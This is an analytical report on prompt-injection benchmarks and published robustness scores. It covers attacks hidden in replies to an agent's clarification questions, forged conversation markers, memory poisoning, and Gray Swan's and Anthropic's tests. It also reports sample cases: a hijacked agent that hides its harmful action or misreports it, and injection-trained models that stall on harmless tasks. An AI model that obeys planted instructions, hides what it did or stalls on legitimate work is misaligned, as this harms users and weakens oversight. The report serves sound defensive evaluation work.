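The paper also compares attacks in ordinary user messages when the request is complete and when the agent has first asked a clarification question. These results are harder to interpret because the attacker had more tries after a question. With a complete request, the testers appended the attacker's goal once, in plain words. After a question, they tried three different framings, and Scale AI counts the scenario as broken if any of them worked. Attack success against Qwen3-32B rose from 29.8% to 55.7%, but three independent tries with a 29.8% success rate would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, so the extra tries alone could explain the rise. The drops for Claude Opus 4.7 (20.1 points), GPT-5.4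 (8.6) and GPT-5.5 (7.4) are more informative because they occurred despite the extra tries.

### Two defences and what they cost

Sehwag and colleagues tried two simple defences on the Gemini models. A prompt guard uses a small classifier to scan messages from tools and the user, and blanks out suspicious passages. A tool filter removes tools that the task does not seem to need. It always keeps ask_user, because removing that tool could make the filter look effective merely by preventing questions.

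| | No defence | Prompt guard | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash: attack success through the reply | 35.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash: tasks completed after a clean reply | 55.2% | 24.7% | 49.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro: attack success through the reply | 24.3% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro: tasks completed after a clean reply | 78.7% | 43.0% | 68.8% |

With Gemini-3.1-Pro, the guard prevented about half of the successful attacks, but also nearly half of the legitimate work. The filter interfered less with legitimate work, but it left most of that model's vulnerability in place. As Siegel explains, the answer that the agent needs and the instruction that it should ignore often arrive in the same message. The guard splits messages at blank lines, so it can't separate an answer from an attack in the same paragraph. The filter can't remove the tool for sending email when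 the user wants an email sent, so the attacker can use that tool too.

### How likely is hostile text in a reply?

The paper describes three routes by which an attack could enter the user's reply, through a document the user consults, a shared chat channel or intermediate software. They are not equally convincing. The document route requires the user to copy the attack along with the answer. That is hard to picture when the missing detail is three or four words, because a user asked which class they mean will type "yoga" themselves. It is easier to picture when the user pastes a long passage with hidden text in it, such as an itinerary or a list of addresses.

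An attack through a shared channel requires no mistake by the user, but an outsider must see the clarification question to give a believable answer. This fits poorly with the paper's assumption that the attacker does not know the task. Intermediate software that lets outsiders alter a reply has a conventional security flaw, which a developer may be able to fix without changing the model. The paper describes all three routes as scenarios and documents no real attack by any of them.

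The danger depends on how often hostile text arrives as well as how often it works. On the tasks where Gemini-3-Flash asked a clarification question, an attack in the reply to its question succeeded 35.7% of the time. On the same tasks, an attack in a tool result succeeded about 2.4% of the time when the user's request was complete. An attack in the reply was thus about 15 times as likely to succeed. If hostile text reaches tool results more than 15 times as often as it reaches replies, tool results remain the greater danger overall. That seems plausible for an assistant that reads a public mailbox and asks its questions in a private chat, but less so for a bot in a busy shared channel. Nobody has published how often hostile text reaches tool results or replies.

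### Is it a failure to obey the user's answer?

Suppose the office-move assistant asks who should get the summary, and the answer is "Maria, and copy in Tom at his private address". The agent should do this if the user wrote the answer, but the model has no way to tell who wrote it.

One can therefore argue that an agent that obeys a reply has done its job, and that the fault lies with whatever allowed a stranger to reply as the user. The usual threat model supports this reading. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, treats only tool results as untrusted and assumes that the attacker cannot alter the user's request. Others decide what counts as an injection by the harm done to the user. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of injection attacks, includes a case in which the hostile instruction was in a Skill, a package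 of instructions for Claude that the user had accepted as trustworthy. Siegel recommends treating every reply as potentially untrusted, whatever channel it comes through.

The benchmark has features of both sides of this dispute, because its ask_user tool returns the user's words as a tool result. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 2.2% of attacks that came through ask_user, but 58.3% of those that came as an ordinary user message after its question. Across the ten models, the rate for user messages ranged from 47.8% to 90.6%. Opus may treat ask_user like any other tool, or it may recognise the stock wrapper, which the user messages did not contain. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Whether the 2.2% result applies to a product may therefore depend on how that product delivers its users' answers.

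Obeying everything in a reply to a clarification question is a poor policy, and so is distrusting all of it. A person who asks a colleague for a name and gets a name plus an order to forward the whole inbox would check before forwarding anything. An agent could likewise act on the part of the reply that answers its question and ask for confirmation before taking any other consequential action. By that standard, an agent fails if it carries out the attacker's goal without checking, even if it had reason to think the user had asked for it.

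The benchmark cannot measure such judgement, however, because its honest replies contain only the missing detail. An agent that discarded everything except that detail would look perfectly secure, but it would also ignore genuine requests that users add to their replies. A fairer test would include some honest replies with added requests.

Defences against ordinary injections may make the issue more pressing. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained to resist instructions in tool results sometimes stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. In one example, the original model found a verification code through its tools and used it to finish a password change that the user had requested. The trained model asked the user for the code, although it had been told to finish without further help. Such training can improve scores on tests of injections in tool results while making the agent rely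 more on replies, which those tests don't cover.

### One missing detail, one round and a fixed attack

Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge three main limits: each request lacks one detail, the agent asks one round of questions, and the attacker does not adapt. They argue that their figures are probably underestimates, since real ambiguity leads to longer exchanges with more places to hide an attack. This is reasonable for cases where hostile text has already arrived, but it doesn't address how often that happens. A longer exchange also gives an honest user more chances to notice that something is wrong.

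The fixed attack also makes the results on complete requests less informative, because a model may score near 0% by having learned to recognise a well-known wrapper. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web content, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks across seven models. After an attacker revised them over up to 64 attempts per task, the range was 30.66% to 95.41%. The success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% to 65.23%, far more than the 4.9 points that the clarification reply added for the same model.

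The two results are not directly comparable, because 64 attempts give the attacker many more chances than one. Many of the successes in *BrowseSafe++* also changed only the agent's answer. For attacks that had to change something in an application, the success rate against GPT-5.5 was 28.52%. Even so, the clarification experiment measured the gap between the two channels using one fixed text, so an attacker who adapted to each channel might narrow or widen it.

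### Conversations that the attacker invents or overhears

An outside attacker can usually place text only once, so they cannot persuade the agent over several messages. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested whether a made-up conversation inside a single tool result could persuade it instead. For each attacker's goal, GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn dialogue in which a user explains why the action is needed and an assistant agrees to it. The study presented the dialogue either as plain text or with forged versions of the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins.

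Forged markers accounted for most of the attack's success. Averaged over models and two benchmarks, plain dialogues succeeded 13.8% of the time and dialogues with forged markers 45.6%. On AgentDojo, a short attack succeeded 32.05% of the time with forged markers and 5.18% in plain text. The dialogue had a less consistent effect. With forged markers, it raised attack success on AgentDojo for four of the six open models, including GLM-4.5 (from 20.3% to 48.1%), but lowered it for Llama 4 and Kimi K2 (from 29.3% to 13.9%).

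All the models date from 2025 or earlier and have been superseded. The method still matters to anyone reading a developer's report, because the paper calls this variant "multi-turn" even though no real user speaks during it. In this report's terms, it is a single-shot tool-use test with an elaborate attack.

An attacker might instead make use of a conversation that really took place. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLure*, assume someone who can read an earlier, harmless exchange between user and agent but cannot change it. The attacker then plants one injection that cites it, for example presenting a fraudulent transfer as the completion of a payment that had failed. On AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.5-27B, this raised attack success from 20.3% for the benchmark's own attack to 33.8%. (The abstract's figure of 67.4% matches the table's entry for completed user tasks.)

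The conversation history explains only part of the increase in attack success. In a separate comparison, the default attack succeeded 24.6% of the time, a persuasive rewrite that didn't refer to the conversation 38.0%, and the full method 44.6%, so citing the conversation added 6.6 points. The conversations were also synthetic and only five messages long, and an attacker who can read a user's chats has already bypassed one defence.

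### More steps and more user messages

More tool calls do not by themselves make an agent easier to hijack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, attack success against GPT-4o-mini, a long-superseded model, fell from 60% when the injection was in the first tool result to 0% when it was in the fifth, partly because some runs ended before the agent reached the injection. Raising the limit on tool calls from three to seven made no real difference. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a defence based on managing the agent's memory, grouped AgentDojo tasks by the number of tool calls they need and found no steady trend for the undefended agent. Attack success peaked at two calls, declined, and rose again at four.

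Most evidence on conversations with several user messages comes from tests in which the user is the attacker. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeed more often when the attacker spreads them over more turns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, tested six small open models on two benchmarks. In one, a malicious user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, which worked 84% of the time. In the other, harmful instructions appear in an otherwise harmless run, and they worked 97% of the time. The figures don't show how much length contributed to these rates, because there is no matching short version of each attack for comparison.

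Their detection work is relevant to longer conversations. They add up small shifts in a model's internal state as each message or tool result arrives, and raise an alarm when the total moves too far towards unsafe behaviour. Ordinary messages also cause small shifts, which accumulate and can mask those from a few hostile messages. In the second benchmark, where only about a quarter of the messages and tool results carried a sign of the attack, a simple version of the monitor caught 7% to 40% of attacks, while a version that corrected for ordinary drift caught 60% to 85%. A monitor that works on short runs may therefore need adjusting for long ones.

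None of these experiments covers a user making a new, honest request while an earlier, failed injection is still in the conversation.

### Attacks that persist in memory

Agents keep notes between tasks because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a planted instruction saved in those notes can do lasting damage. An email that misstates the user's wishes might affect one invoice, but if the agent saves the false claim as a preference, every later invoice is at risk. According to *Bad Memory* (2026), earlier research treated injections as succeeding or failing within a single session.

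In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked such instructions across sessions. They linked AgentDojo tasks into sequences and put one poisoned tool result in the first session. Each later session began with a fresh prompt and a new, legitimate request, so the attack could affect it only through memory. They tested five memory systems with the fairly recent GPT-5.6 Luna and used another model to tune the attack text for each system. The table shows results for the tuned attacks on 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions.

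| Memory system | Succeeded in the first session | Later tasks affected | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

A test that stopped after the first session would have reported a 4.3% success rate for the agent with Graphiti, but the attack took effect later in 30.1% of its sequences. The last column partly reflects sequence length, since each additional task gives the attack another chance to succeed. Sequence length does not affect the middle column, which is also higher than the first for every system.

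The systems differ because they store and retrieve text differently. Graphiti usually stored the attack but returned short facts that often left it out, whereas A-MEM searches whole session notes and retrieved the attack in over 90% of later tasks. An agent that had obeyed the attack sometimes spread it by recording the action in a new note. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such notes can make a planted instruction look like established practice.

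The attack was less effective when the agent's memory was fuller. When the agent had already stored about 50 harmless conversations and the sequences mixed all four kinds of work, the attack reached at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. With Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of sequences. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover such attacks. A low attack success rate from single sessions, with or without safeguards, is therefore weak evidence that an agent with memory across sessions is robust.

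## What interaction the common injection benchmarks contain

Most published injection scores come from single-session tests. In the benchmarks that developers cite, the user makes one request or follows a script, and nobody replies if the agent writes back. Other benchmarks simulate a user who answers questions and makes new requests, but they don't include an attacker.

### Early designs

Later benchmarks followed InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024. InjecAgent starts in the middle of a task. The model receives a user's request, a tool call already made on its behalf, and the output of that call with the attacker's text inside. The attack succeeds if the model then calls the tool the attacker wanted. AgentDojo lets the agent do the whole task itself, so it may open an email containing the attacker's text on its third tool call or never open it.

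WASP, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, moved the test to web browsing. The attacker is an ordinary user of a simulated website who can only post issues or comments, which is a realistic limit for a stranger. WASP measures separately how often agents start following the attacker's instructions and how often they achieve the attacker's goal. The first rate was much higher because agents often failed partway through. A low rate of completed attacks can therefore result from an agent's limited ability, and it may rise as agents improve.

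BrowseSafe-Bench, from the search company Perplexity, is a collection of web pages, some with injections. Its score measures how well a model distinguishes the pages with injections from those without. This helps a developer choose a filter, but the benchmark doesn't test agents, so it doesn't show what an agent would do with a page that the filter missed. BrowseSafe++, whose adaptive attacker sharply raised success rates, does measure what models do with the pages.

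| Benchmark | What the user does | Where the attack enters | What counts as success | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Makes one request, before the test begins | Output of the first tool call | The agent calls the attacker's tool | Single-shot tool use with a scripted start |
| AgentDojo | Makes one complete request | Tool results, such as emails and files | A program finds the attacker's change in the environment | Single-shot tool use |
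| WASP | Makes one complete request | Posts on a simulated website | Two scores: the agent starts on the attacker's goal, or achieves it | Single-shot tool use |
| BrowseSafe-Bench | Nothing | The text and code of a web page | A detector misses the injection | None, since no agent acts |
| Gray Swan's arena | Speaks only in a prewritten conversation | A tool result, file or web page at the end of that conversation | A harmful action, which in most scenarios must also stay hidden | Single-shot tool use with a scripted history |

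Dziemian and colleagues compare their arena with eight earlier benchmarks of agent security. Their comparison has columns for indirect attacks, concealment, three surfaces and regular updates, but none for whether a user takes part.

### Gray Swan's arena

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. The benchmark grew out of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Anthropic proposed the competition, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but it also lets them train against attacks much like the ones they will later report on. That is one reason Gray Swan's plan to hold new competitions with new scenarios matters.

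Of the 41 scenarios in the first competition, 18 involve text-based tools, 15 involve coding and 8 involve operating a computer through its screen. Four served as a pilot, so the published rates cover the other 37. The attacker's goal always resembles the user's task, which makes it harder to spot than an order to forward a whole inbox. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and a planted marketing email tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, the user wants to post a five-star review, but the hijacked agent posts a one-star review and reports that it posted five stars.

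In 32 of the scenarios, an attack has to pass two judges. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action. A language model then reads the agent's visible response and scores it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether it gives any sign of the injection. Seven scenarios use only the program, and two use only the language model. Dziemian and colleagues require attacks to be concealed because few users will read a long log of tool calls, so the final answer is their best chance to notice an attack.

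This demand affects models unequally. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its response also satisfied the second judge about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Dividing the published 0.5% for Opus by its 24% share suggests that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, compared with 16% for Gemini. Gemini was therefore about 8 times as likely as Opus to take the harmful action, and 17 times as likely to both take it and hide it. The second ratio is more useful when a user can undo the damage, and the first is more useful when they can't, for example because the money has already been sent.

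In one of the paper's sample rubrics, a response that "asks for confirmation before executing" scores 2 or 3 out of 10, which counts as a failed attack. No user ever answers the request for confirmation.

In nearly 57,000 attempts, attackers made up for the missing user by planting invented messages from the user and the assistant. In one example, the fake assistant asks whether to cancel a medical consultation and the fake user tells it to proceed. These attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time, slightly above the average of 3.2%. When the researchers reran successful attacks on other models, forged conversation was among the three most effective strategies, succeeding around 30% of the time. The arena therefore tests whether an agent acts on a forged approval, but not what it does to get approval from a real user.

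Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because the competitors knew more about the agent's task than real attackers would. That claim is too strong, since better attackers might have found more successful attacks.

### From a competition to a fixed set of attacks

Gray Swan can't hold a competition for every new model, so it saves successful attacks and reruns them on new models. For the first such set, it took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, 2,679 in all. Far more of these came from attacks on weak models than on strong ones, with 344 that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks seldom transfer from weak models to strong ones. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3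 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A robust new model would therefore be tested mostly on attacks that had worked on weaker ones. For the 2026 sets that developers now cite, Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, which should reduce the problem.

A model that was targeted in the competition has the opposite disadvantage, because people tailored attacks to it. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the first set, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks tailored to it worked again, so those 44 accounted for a third or more of its failures despite being less than 2% of the set. Anthropic now reports scores only for models that the competitors did not target.

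Developers report the chance that at least one attack succeeds in 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios. Each attempt uses a ready-made attack from the set, so 15 attempts represent a persistent attacker who has good attacks but does not adapt them.

### The published scores

Two versions of the benchmark are in use. The first has 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, in 28 scenarios. The second adds attacks from the second quarter. Anthropic's copy has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, while OpenAI's has 1,810 attacks in an unstated number of scenarios. The table shows the attack success rate at 15 attempts.

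| Model | First-quarter set | Both quarters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
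| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | Anthropic (first), OpenAI (second) |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | Anthropic |

Anthropic published the 2.0% figure for Claude Opus 5 in that model's system card. The 4.8% figure for Opus 5 is in the later card for Fable 5.1. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* repeated the 2.0% figure, along with the 2.8% for Fable 5.

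Anthropic used a larger set of attacks for the second figure than for the first. It also tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards the first time, but the second time it left on its standard classifiers for dangerous requests, which can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. It kept its protections against prompt injection off in both tests.

The new scenarios probably explain most of the rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no older Claude model to fall back on, also scored worse on the larger set. If Opus 5's rate in the 28 old scenarios stayed at 2.0%, its average in the nine new ones would be (37 × 4.8 − 28 × 2.0) / 9, or about 13.5%.

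The fallback could still have affected the result. About 60% of Fable 5's runs fell back to an older model, so its 6.5% describes a combination of two models. Anthropic argues that the fallback does no harm, because attacks succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that the older model answered and 1.43% of the runs that Fable 5 answered itself. But the fallbacks were concentrated in coding, and attacks on coding agents rarely worked in Fable 5.1's results, so the comparison may reflect easier scenarios rather than an equally robust fallback. Anthropic would have to run the same scenarios with the fallback on and off to find out.

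Both run-level rates are also higher than the 0.6% Anthropic reports for a single attempt against Fable 5. Averaging over scenarios can give a lower rate than counting all runs together if the weakest scenarios contain the most attacks, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is most comparable to Opus 5's 4.8%, since both come from the larger set, but the comparison is still loose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the result for a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" without listing the safeguards. If they include protection against injections, Astra was tested with a defense that Opus 5 lacked. Anthropic faces a similar uncertainty when it tests other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may have extra safeguards. Neither developer states whether an attack in the new sets must stay hidden to count.

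The scores also have no error bars, and the set has only 37 scenarios. Each counts equally, so the 3.7-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra is equivalent to total failure in one or two scenarios. Failures seem to be concentrated in some scenarios. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on the first-quarter set. If every scenario carried that risk, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but the reported figure is 20.0%. The set is stronger evidence that Opus 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, where the gap is around 20 points, than it is for a ranking of Opus 5 and Astra.

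Fable 5.1's 1.0% is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Most of the risk was in operating a computer through its screen, where the rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with text-based tools. The 4.1% is the relevant figure for someone choosing a desktop agent. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (2026).

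Older Gray Swan figures don't belong in the table. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in an earlier benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. That benchmark used different attacks and a different maximum number of attempts, so comparing its 63% with Opus 5's 2.0% would greatly overstate the progress between the two models. Using Opus 4.5's 0.5% from the public competition would understate it, because that figure is a share of all attempts, including many poor ones.

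### A vendor's benchmark

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models. Its tasks come from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments, and its attacks are modelled on real ones that PromptArmor's researchers have found. As an AI security company, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that attacks succeed, and it advertises the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates against leading models.

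On the leaderboard, labelled k=5, attack success is 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5, and 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra does better than Opus 5 here and worse on Gray Swan's set, but the margins of error, about four points on each side, overlap, so the two tests don't really contradict each other. Both tests show that Astra is far more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger evidence than either score alone because the attacks come from different sources.

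PromptArmor describes the tasks as "long-horizon" and gives the example of an agent that analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The term refers to the amount of work in a task, all of which an agent could do after a single request.

### Benchmarks with a user but no attacker

The best-known tests in which the agent talks with a user are tau-bench, from 2024, and its successor tau2-bench. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. At the end, a program checks the company's database, so an agent that books the wrong flight fails even if it was polite. Tau2-bench adds a telecoms company whose customers have their own tools, and the agent has to guide them through the steps that only they can take.

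*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests clarification and follow-up requests together. Each of its 2,620 conversations begins with a vague request. In one, the simulated user asks when the big game is, meaning a Lakers basketball game in October, and reveals the details as the agent asks. Once the agent has answered, the user makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. The best of nine agents resolved 69.6% of requests, but the highest rate for completing all three requests in a conversation was 39.8%. Every model did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request.

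For coding, *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) turns ordinary programming tasks into conversations with one of three kinds of user: one who makes precise corrections, one who gives vague instructions, and one who changes the goal halfway. The roles come from a study of real coding sessions, in which 41% of turns were pushback from the user. In the paper's worked example, an agent with the full task description fixed a bug by changing one line. With the vague user, it fixed the bug but rewrote so much that ten previously passing tests failed. The pilot covers only 11 tasks, so it illustrates how a user's style can matter but doesn't estimate how often it does.

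These benchmarks contain no attacks, but their failure rates are relevant to security because they show how often an agent loses track of a conversation even when no one is attacking it.

### Putting the user and the attacker in one test

The components for a test with both a user and an attacker exist. Tau-bench has a user who talks with the agent during the task and a program that checks the result, Gray Swan has thousands of tested attacks, and OpenAI already simulates users in its tests of conversations about mental health. The clarification experiment by Sehwag and colleagues includes both a user and an attacker, but only for one question and answer. Extending it to a longer conversation would take more than adding an email with an injection to tau-bench's retail environment.

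Before a benchmark can include a user who can talk to the agent, its scoring has to change. The user may ask for something that a fixed check would count as an attack, such as an email to a removal firm. The tester has to record in advance what the user wants and would approve, and the scoring program has to compare the agent's actions with that record.

Runs are also hard to compare. ToolTurns generates each follow-up from the conversation so far, so two agents soon face different requests. An attack that changes one of the agent's answers also changes what the user asks next, so a tester who compares it with a separate clean run can't tell whether the attack or the changed requests caused a different result. Continuing both versions from one saved conversation, as Sehwag and colleagues did, avoids this. The tester also needs to record whether the agent read the attack at all. Fewer than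 40% of harmless conversations fully succeed in ToolTurns, so some attacks would fail only because the agent had already made a mistake.

The expense of adding user replies to these tests is a valid objection. Fable 5.1's Gray Swan score took more than 7,000 runs. Four user replies in each would add over 28,000 messages, and the agent would have more work to do after every one. An adaptive attacker would multiply the expense again. Testers can reduce it by reusing the opening of a saved conversation and running only what follows the attack.

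### When the simulated user is unrealistic

A simulated user can directly distort an injection score. Suppose the agent has read the stranger's email and asks whether to send the summary to Maria and to an address the stranger supplied. A simulator instructed to be cooperative may approve, which makes the agent look weaker than it would with an attentive person. A simulator given information about the attack may refuse everything suspicious, which raises the agent's score because of the simulated user's caution.

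What the simulator can see matters for the same reason. Brehme and colleagues show theirs the correct solution and every change to the code so that it can give useful feedback. In a security test, such a user would catch sabotage that many programmers would miss. Gholami and colleagues show their simulator only the messages, not the tool calls. This is closer to a user who reads only the chat, though a real user might also check the "sent" folder.

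Simulators also invent details. Gholami and colleagues forbid their simulator to attribute to the assistant any names, numbers or dates that never appeared in the conversation. In an injection test, an invented recipient could make an uncompromised agent look hijacked. The simulator is also a language model, so it may be vulnerable to injection too. If the agent quotes the stranger's email in its question, the simulated user may follow the email's instructions and approve the transfer. Real users also fall for persuasive emails, though probably different ones.

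Benchmark developers try to catch bad messages before the agent sees them. In ToolTurns, a second step checks each message for eleven kinds of fault, and a third rewrites those that fail. In a test of 1,272 messages, the system rewrote 536, and a separate set of fixed rules then detected 41.2% fewer faults in them. Human raters preferred the new version in 63.3% of 120 pairs. The same model writes, checks and rewrites the messages, so it may miss its own habitual mistakes. Brehme and colleagues use a different model to do the checking.

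Such error rates may be tolerable when agents fail a third of ordinary requests, but they are a serious problem when attacks succeed 1% of the time. Like a judge's false alarms, wrong approvals in 2% of conversations could then produce most of the score. Testers can expose this problem by running each scenario twice from the same saved conversation, once with a simulated user who approves everything and once with one who approves nothing. The simulator's judgement hardly matters if the two results are close, but a large gap means the score depends mainly on the tester's assumptions about people.

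## What Anthropic reports

Alongside results from Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic publishes results from its own injection tests on coding, desktop and browser agents. The system card for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026, compares four models on all three tests and gives enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic. Anthropic has released several models since, most recently the one announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That model's card also has an injection section, which Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers. The July percentages therefore illustrate how Anthropic tests its models but don't measure how its current best model performs.

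### Three tests and their attackers

The coding test uses Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human insight to find injections that work. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and each of 14 scenarios in which an agent operates a desktop through the screen. The browser test uses attacks by professional red-teamers, who look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them, and allows 10 attempts at each of 129 environments.

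Anthropic describes all three attackers as adaptive, but Shade, the attacker in the coding test, was adapted to earlier models on the same 40 scenarios and then transferred to the new ones. The card doesn't name the earlier models. If Claude Opus 4.8 was one of them, part of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 may come from attacks that suited the older model. In earlier cards, Anthropic also reported a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the latest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when the card came out.

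Anthropic calls its assumptions about the attacker "deliberately permissive". A real attacker seldom knows the user's set-up, and each extra attempt makes detection more likely, so there is good reason to think that the results for 200 attempts overstate the risk from an ordinary attacker. But this reasoning covers only the attacker's knowledge and persistence. An attacker who can insert text into a user's reply has a way in that tool results don't provide, however many attempts are made.

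| Line | Coding | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Not stated; probably single-shot tool use | Not stated; probably single-shot tool use | Not stated; probably single-shot tool use |
| Channel | Tool results | Tool results, including what the agent sees on screen | Screenshots and page text |
| Attacker | Shade, trained on the same scenarios against earlier models | Shade, optimised on the same scenarios | Professional red-teamers; whether they revised attacks against each new model is not stated |
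| Surface | Coding environments; product not stated | Graphical desktop; product not stated | Claude Cowork |
| Safeguards | Off, and with probes | Off, and with probes | Off, and with auto mode |
| Unit and attempt budget | Attempts and scenarios; 200 attempts at each of 40 | Attempts and scenarios; 200 attempts at each of 14 | Attempts and scenarios; 10 attempts at each of 129 |
| Success rule | Not stated | Not stated | A program checks the environment; treatment of questions and unfinished tasks not stated |

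Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both checks.

For the browser test, Anthropic chose environments where the agent always sees the attack, so no agent gets credit for resisting an attack it never read. Anthropic also kept these environments out of the models' training.

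### Results with safeguards off and on

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of broken scenarios in brackets. All results use extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5, with looser safeguards in a few fields such as biology.

| Model | Coding, off | Coding, probes | Desktop, off | Desktop, probes | Browser, off | Browser, auto mode |
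|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.41% (11) | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

Opus 5 is far more robust than Opus 4.8 on every surface. Sonnet 5 is more robust than Opus 5 in coding and in the browser, but less robust on the desktop. Mythos 5 has the most surprising results. According to Anthropic, it had the best score yet on Gray Swan's benchmark at its release, and it is about as robust as Opus 5 in coding, but in the browser without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded almost as often as on Opus 4.8.

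Extended thinking has no consistent effect on robustness. Turning it off raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. Anthropic reports results with and without extended thinking for every model that has both settings, so developers can look up the one they use.

Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser environments, but only with auto mode on. Auto mode also cut the attack success rate against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero and left Opus 4.8 with one successful attack in 1,290 attempts, so Opus 5's zero mostly reflects the strength of auto mode and can't be used to rank the models. If each environment counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar environments where an attacker would succeed within ten attempts.

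Neither browser column gives the risk for a Cowork user who has auto mode off. Cowork always runs the probes, but Anthropic left out the probes-only configuration because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest set-up. For Mythos 5, that user's risk presumably lies somewhere between zero and 3.70%. The coding test has a result for probes but none for auto mode, which was the default permission mode in Claude Code by September, according to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1.

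The Opus 5 card also has no figures for how often the agent finished the user's task with the safeguards on, so readers can't tell how much legitimate work the safeguards blocked in reaching zero successful attacks.

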